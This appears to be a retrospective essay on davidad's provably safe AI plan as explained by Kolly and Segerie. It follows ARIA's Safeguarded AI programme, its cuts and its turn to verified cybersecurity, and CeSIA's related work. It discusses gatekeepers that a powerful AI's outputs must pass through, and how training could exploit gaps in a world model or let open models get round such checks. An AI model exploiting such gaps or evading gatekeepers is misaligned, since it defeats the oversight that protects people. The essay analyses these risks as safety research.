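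These results are good evidence for one part of davidad's hypothesis, that people can leave the search for proofs to an AI they don't trust. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) expected language models to be good at this because, if a model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kolly and Segerie had suggested scaling up software verification as an intermediate step towards the full plan, and AI companies have begun to do it for their own reasons.

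Much of the zero-day objection still holds, however. The October proofs don't rule out other kinds of bugs, and they assume a particular model of the processor and of the Linux operating system. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker, and that a mistake in any of them can invalidate the result. The blogger kirancodes gives an example in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that the verified program runs on.

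These proofs are also about ordinary programs, which people can read and which run on documented machines. They don't show that anyone can verify a large neural network acting over time, and no comparable documentation exists for a town or an economy. Keles adds that correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users, much as a comfortable seat is harder to specify than a car's engine. This matters for davidad's plan because most of its desiderata are about people.

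The sceptical reviewer proposed a more demanding test, an AI-designed factory that builds robots with superhuman efficiency. The reviewer found it quite implausible that anyone could prove such a factory safe, but thought AI would have to manage at least this much to be useful. The proof would have to cover the machinery, the software, the workers and presumably whatever the robots do after they leave. A defender could reply that ending the acute risk period doesn't require such a factory, but it would still help to know what it does require. The reviewer complained that neither the explainer nor davidad's agenda as a whole gives enough concrete examples.

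### The authors' own criticisms, and how the plan would fail

The first of Kolly and Segerie's own criticisms is that the major laboratories would have to agree to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needed a lot of computation. The sceptical reviewer doubted that this was politically feasible even if all the technology worked. Because the plan needs AI that is nearly AGI, the laboratories would also have to hold back just when AGI was within reach, and one that refused could make the plan fail.

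Segerie and Kolly also worry that the plan depends on many parts all working. If davidad's four hypotheses were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. They consider reinforcement learning a weak part. MuZero, they note, can't effectively handle Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, and the real world contains much more hidden information.

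Another of Segerie and Kolly's main criticisms concerns political bargaining. A solver can pick a fair compromise only after someone decides who the stakeholders are, who speaks for them and how much weight each one gets. Segerie and Kolly mention countries, religions, companies and people not yet born. In the annex, davidad argues that rivals will be more willing to join a coalition if they can see how it would govern the result. He imagines something like the International Space Station, with many countries and companies each contributing a part. He concedes that the plan still has to settle who gets bargaining power, and suggests citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. One commenter saw the plan as an elaborate way of boxing in an AI, and thought governance and coordination would be harder than the mathematics.

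Much could go wrong with the plan, so it matters a great deal whether davidad is right that people would notice a false hypothesis before deployment. He is right almost by definition about model checking, because if nobody can find a proof, there is no certificate and the policy isn't deployed. People would also notice if the world model were too slow to run or too complicated to understand.

But they could also believe that the model or the list of conditions was good enough when it wasn't. The proof would then succeed, and nothing would look wrong. The plan includes AI systems that search for gaps in the model and the conditions, and they would probably find many. But training will also tend to find and use any gap in the model that lets a policy score higher. In his comment on the draft, Soares warned that anything able to find the policy puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. The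 memory error beneath the verified zlib was found only because somebody attacked the running program after the proof had succeeded.

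## How the roadmap fared and what CeSIA took from the plan

The explainer's annex includes a roadmap that goes from small experiments to an international project in about six years. The roadmap assumes that everything happens as fast as possible, so a delay of a year or two would be only weak evidence against the plan.

| Stage | Target date | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small experiments | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic work and proofs of concept |
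| 2. Industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Projects inside AI companies that make good use of their computing power |
| 3. Laboratory commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | A formal agreement among laboratories to invest more in OAA |
| 4. International consortium | 2029, with planning from 2024 | Building OAA itself |

Commitments from the laboratories are "the critical thing" in this roadmap. To get them, davidad would need respected allies inside the laboratories, introductions to their chief executives and a public position paper "with legendary names". The consortium's date is partly political, because people who want AI to advance quickly might see a later start as an attempt to slow them down.

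### Money and allies came before prototypes

Segerie reviewed his own post, comparing the roadmap with events around the start of 2025, and called the review an informal personal opinion. He found the project on track except for the technical work. davidad had become a programme director at ARIA in 2023, with a budget that Segerie puts at $74 million over four years. He had published the position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had joined the programme as scientific director. Segerie concluded that davidad had gone straight to stage 3 and almost completed it.

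That seems too generous. The roadmap requires a formal agreement among AI laboratories, but davidad had government money and famous co-authors. These may help persuade laboratories, but they don't commit any of them to spend anything.

The early experiments had gone much less well. One was to teach language models to write in PRISM, a language for describing systems to a model checker. Researchers would have a language model describe existing PRISM models in plain English, then train it to write the PRISM models from those descriptions. Segerie thought that AI could more or less do this already and that better models would learn to do it fully without a dedicated effort.

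Segerie's verdict on another experiment, having a language model guide the model checker's search, was "Nope". Researchers would record the choices that the checker's hand-written rules of thumb produce on many problems, train a language model to imitate those choices, and then reward it for solving new problems quickly.

He gave the same verdict on a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", which researchers were supposed to build and then adapt to smart electricity grids. Kolly and Segerie don't explain what it would look like. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Vanessa Kosoy for half a year had no idea what it could mean, and Kosoy couldn't guess either. This was the only part of the plan the reader knew something about, and it seemed like nonsense to them. Someone else guessed that it meant a small version of ARIA's *gatekeeper*, a verified system that a powerful AI's outputs must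 pass through before they take effect. They later found a funding call in which ARIA asked for prototypes in environments such as Atari games.

The phrase can have a sensible meaning. Suppose researchers know only that an enemy in the game turns round at a ledge with a probability between 20% and 60%. They could train a policy to do as well as possible in the worst case, then try to prove that Mario falls into a pit in at most 1% of games. That would be a small version of the plan's first two steps. But if Kosoy couldn't guess that meaning, an intern would have needed more instructions. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 is a start, but they tested it only on problems where the state doesn't change, and the state changes in even the simplest platform game.

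Segerie argued that if the prototype was simple, somebody should have built it within two years, and if it wasn't, people should know that. The sceptical reviewer also wanted prototypes, but expected them to fail and preferred to find out early. As far as this reviewer knew, most of the technical work had gone into mathematical foundations. I think Segerie is right that the prototype didn't have to wait for that work. It is hard to write a world model in a language that doesn't exist yet, which is a reason to do the mathematics first, but a video game doesn't need a language that also covers chemistry and economics.

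### From davidad's draft to ARIA's programme

By March 2024, davidad had stopped using the name "OAA", though he still considered his ARIA programme, Safeguarded AI, an open agency architecture. Two months later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reduced the approach to a world model, a safety specification (the equivalent of the desiderata) and a verifier, which together produce a quantitative guarantee.

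The paper's definition is much looser than the original plan. Researchers can use one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, so credal sets are optional. The model can leave out whatever doesn't matter for the task. The definition doesn't require a bargaining solver, a time limit or a plan to end the acute risk period, so a controller for a single reservoir could qualify. This looseness probably made it easier to find co-authors, but it also lets people support guaranteed safe AI without believing in the bold plan.

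The looser version has spread further. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites the paper in its section on "guaranteed safety by design" and lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction. It warns that some of these models are still hard to build.

In its original thesis of early 2024, ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its political aim was to use that success to help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. ARIA divided the programme into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications.

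### The 2025 and 2026 cuts

For the machine-learning track, ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's £59 million, to one non-profit organisation. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set an application deadline of 1 October 2025 for work that would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

Close to the deadline, davidad told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA announced the decision in November. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than davidad expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the track was meant to develop, so ARIA moved the £18 million to mathematical tools.

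This fits the original plan fairly well. The modellers in the explainer were always going to be language models close to AGI, which ARIA didn't need to build. But the programme now depends more on models that AI companies train. Ammann acknowledges in the May 2026 thesis that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, even if nobody has to trust it blindly.

ARIA also cancelled a planned call for cyber-physical applications, which are systems such as energy grids where software controls physical processes. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than giving customers general chat access. According to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

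This matters more for davidad's plan than the loss of the machine-learning track. A gatekeeper protects people only if the AI can't bypass it, and anyone can run an openly available model without one. According to Ammann's thesis, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. The roadmap's consortium isn't due until 2029, but ARIA is no longer counting on that kind of agreement. Segerie had already written in his review that international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck than he had thought.

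By the time Ammann published the thesis, she had replaced davidad as programme director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) says that directors typically serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension, and that davidad handed over after almost three. ARIA says he decided to become a technical adviser. ARIA left the contracts and funding for the tools unchanged. Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, so the handover looks ordinary.

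### What survives in the 2026 thesis

The search for a meta-ontology continues. Ammann compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, the idea behind SQL databases, and wants a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge that AI agents would use most. The language is meant to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's own project as closed by September 2026, along with several others on theory, but "closed" may only mean the work was finished.

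davidad's version-control systems survive in a more ambitious form. Ammann wants a database that checks proofs as it stores them, so that every theorem in it is true if the proof checker and its axioms are sound. When two people's changes conflict, the database should identify the condition they violate, where ordinary version control would show only the lines of text that differ. The elicitors survive too, as tools that help people state their goals and find hidden assumptions. This work has become more important, because the more proofs AI writes, the more safety depends on the specifications that people approve.

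Certificates are still central, and the thesis puts a lot of hope in *neural certificates*. For the reservoir, a neural network would give every possible state a risk score *V*, which can also depend on how many hours of the week are left. A checker then has to prove that:

- *V* is never negative, and is at least 1 whenever the town has flooded
- *V* is at most 0.01 at the start of the week
- from any state without a flood, the expected value of *V* an hour later is no higher than it is now, under every distribution the world model allows.

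If all this holds, the probability of a flood that week is at most 1%. The score can't rise on average, so its expected value at the first flood or the end of the week, whichever comes first, is at most 0.01. Because the score is at least 1 when a flood happens, a flood probability above 1% would push that expected value above 0.01.

Each check covers only one hour, so errors don't build up over the week as they can with over-approximation. An untrusted AI can search for *V*, but the checker must still confirm the conditions for every state in the model, which is difficult when the model is large.

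### The turn to cybersecurity

Working on cybersecurity lets the programme avoid many of the doubts readers raised about the world model. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA argues that an attack over a network can only send bits to code running on hardware, so its possible effects are bounded and people can, in principle, describe them all. The model doesn't have to cover chemistry or an economy. ARIA excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, and estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

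Even this smaller world isn't fully modelled yet. Manufacturers typically specify a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of prose, and two implementers may interpret the same passage differently. Proofs have also taken a lot of work. ARIA estimates that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

The call offered £20 million for teams to build important software and prove its security properties, in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies for six weeks, an independent red team attacks the result for one, and the last week is for review and choosing the next target. Red-teaming is a good response to cases like the verified zlib library, because attackers can find mistakes that lie outside the proof. Teams can also learn from these mistakes without serious harm, which would not be true of a policy meant to end the acute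 risk period.

By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight of these projects, with targets that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In November, ARIA was still accepting proposals and reviewing them every quarter. The projects can run until the end of November 2027. If they go well, they will show that AI can make verified software practical on a larger scale, but they will provide little evidence about whether a short list of conditions can prevent a catastrophe.

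### How much the explainer contributed

One reader commented that the explainer was among their first introductions to davidad's ideas. It convinced them that the plan was crazy but "maybe not impossible", and led them to work on initiatives like the multi-author paper. This is the clearest evidence that the explainer influenced a reader's work, though it doesn't show how much that reader contributed to the paper.

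More than 30 LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum posts and comments link to the explainer, the latest from March 2026. Many probably only cite it, but some of the posts build on the plan. One from May 2023 sets out a roadmap for a collaborative prototype, and another from December 2023 proposes the "Gaia Network" as an incremental path to OAA. *Why I find Davidad's plan interesting*, from May 2024, grew out of a weekend research sprint and later discussions with Segerie.

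The plan reached governments and research funders mainly through davidad. He took the ARIA job, wrote the first thesis and led the paper that the Singapore document cites. Ammann's thesis lists 17 works for further reading, including that paper but not the explainer. I see no sign that ARIA hired davidad or funded his programme because of Kolly and Segerie's post. They made a hard proposal readable when little else did, which probably brought in some people and useful criticism, but the programme would most likely have gone ahead without them.

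### CeSIA and constructability

Segerie's organisation, the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), was founded in March 2024. A month later, Segerie published a post on *constructability*, the idea that AI systems could write a very capable AI as ordinary code that people can read. In his review of the explainer, he says davidad's plan inspired this idea. He suggests that the plan might "decay gracefully" into constructability if people gave up formal verification and relied on traditional software engineering.

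For the reservoir, AI would replace davidad's neural network with a program with separate parts for forecasting rain, estimating the lake level and setting the gates. Engineers would review and test each part, and could replace the one that forecasts rain without changing the others. They could see why a gate had opened, but they wouldn't get a proof that the flood risk is below 1%.

This avoids the model-checking problem and doesn't require a formal model of the whole world. But people can't write down everything they know how to do. The Singapore document, discussing the related idea of turning what a neural network has learned into verified code, gives the example of a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but not the image processing they use to recognise their mother. If much of intelligence is like recognising a face, the code will be either too weak or too long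 for anyone to read. davidad's point that the best play in Go may be beyond human understanding is a bigger problem for constructability than for his plan, because his plan can rely on proofs.

CeSIA's textbook also covers safe-by-design AI, the broader approach of building AI to be safe by construction instead of testing and correcting an opaque model. But Segerie has been cautious about promoting it. He still thought davidad's plan was the only one that could produce an AI able to end the acute risk period, and liked that it could do so somewhat democratically, but he expected it to come too late. He called the complete lack of prototypes his "number one concern" in deciding whether to recommend more safe-by-design agendas to policymakers. This seems reasonable, since there was no working example to show them. ARIA's cybersecurity projects may partly change that, though they will produce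 verified software rather than an AI trained and checked inside a world model.

CeSIA works mainly on policy, evaluation and red lines, which are limits that governments would agree no AI may cross. Segerie's LessWrong posts since its founding have a similar focus, and include a review of methods for evaluating AI safety, work on detecting misuse and a guide to reducing the risk that AI schemes against its developers. In September 2025 he posted a global call for red lines, signed by Nobel laureates, former heads of state and more than 200 prominent figures. That post received 328 points, compared with 91 for the post on constructability.

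Red lines resemble davidad's desiderata because both prohibit certain outcomes and leave the rest open. But laws have long worked this way, so the resemblance isn't evidence that CeSIA got the idea from him. Governments can also adopt red lines for the AI systems that companies already build, without waiting for a world model or a proof. Segerie himself links davidad's plan to constructability.
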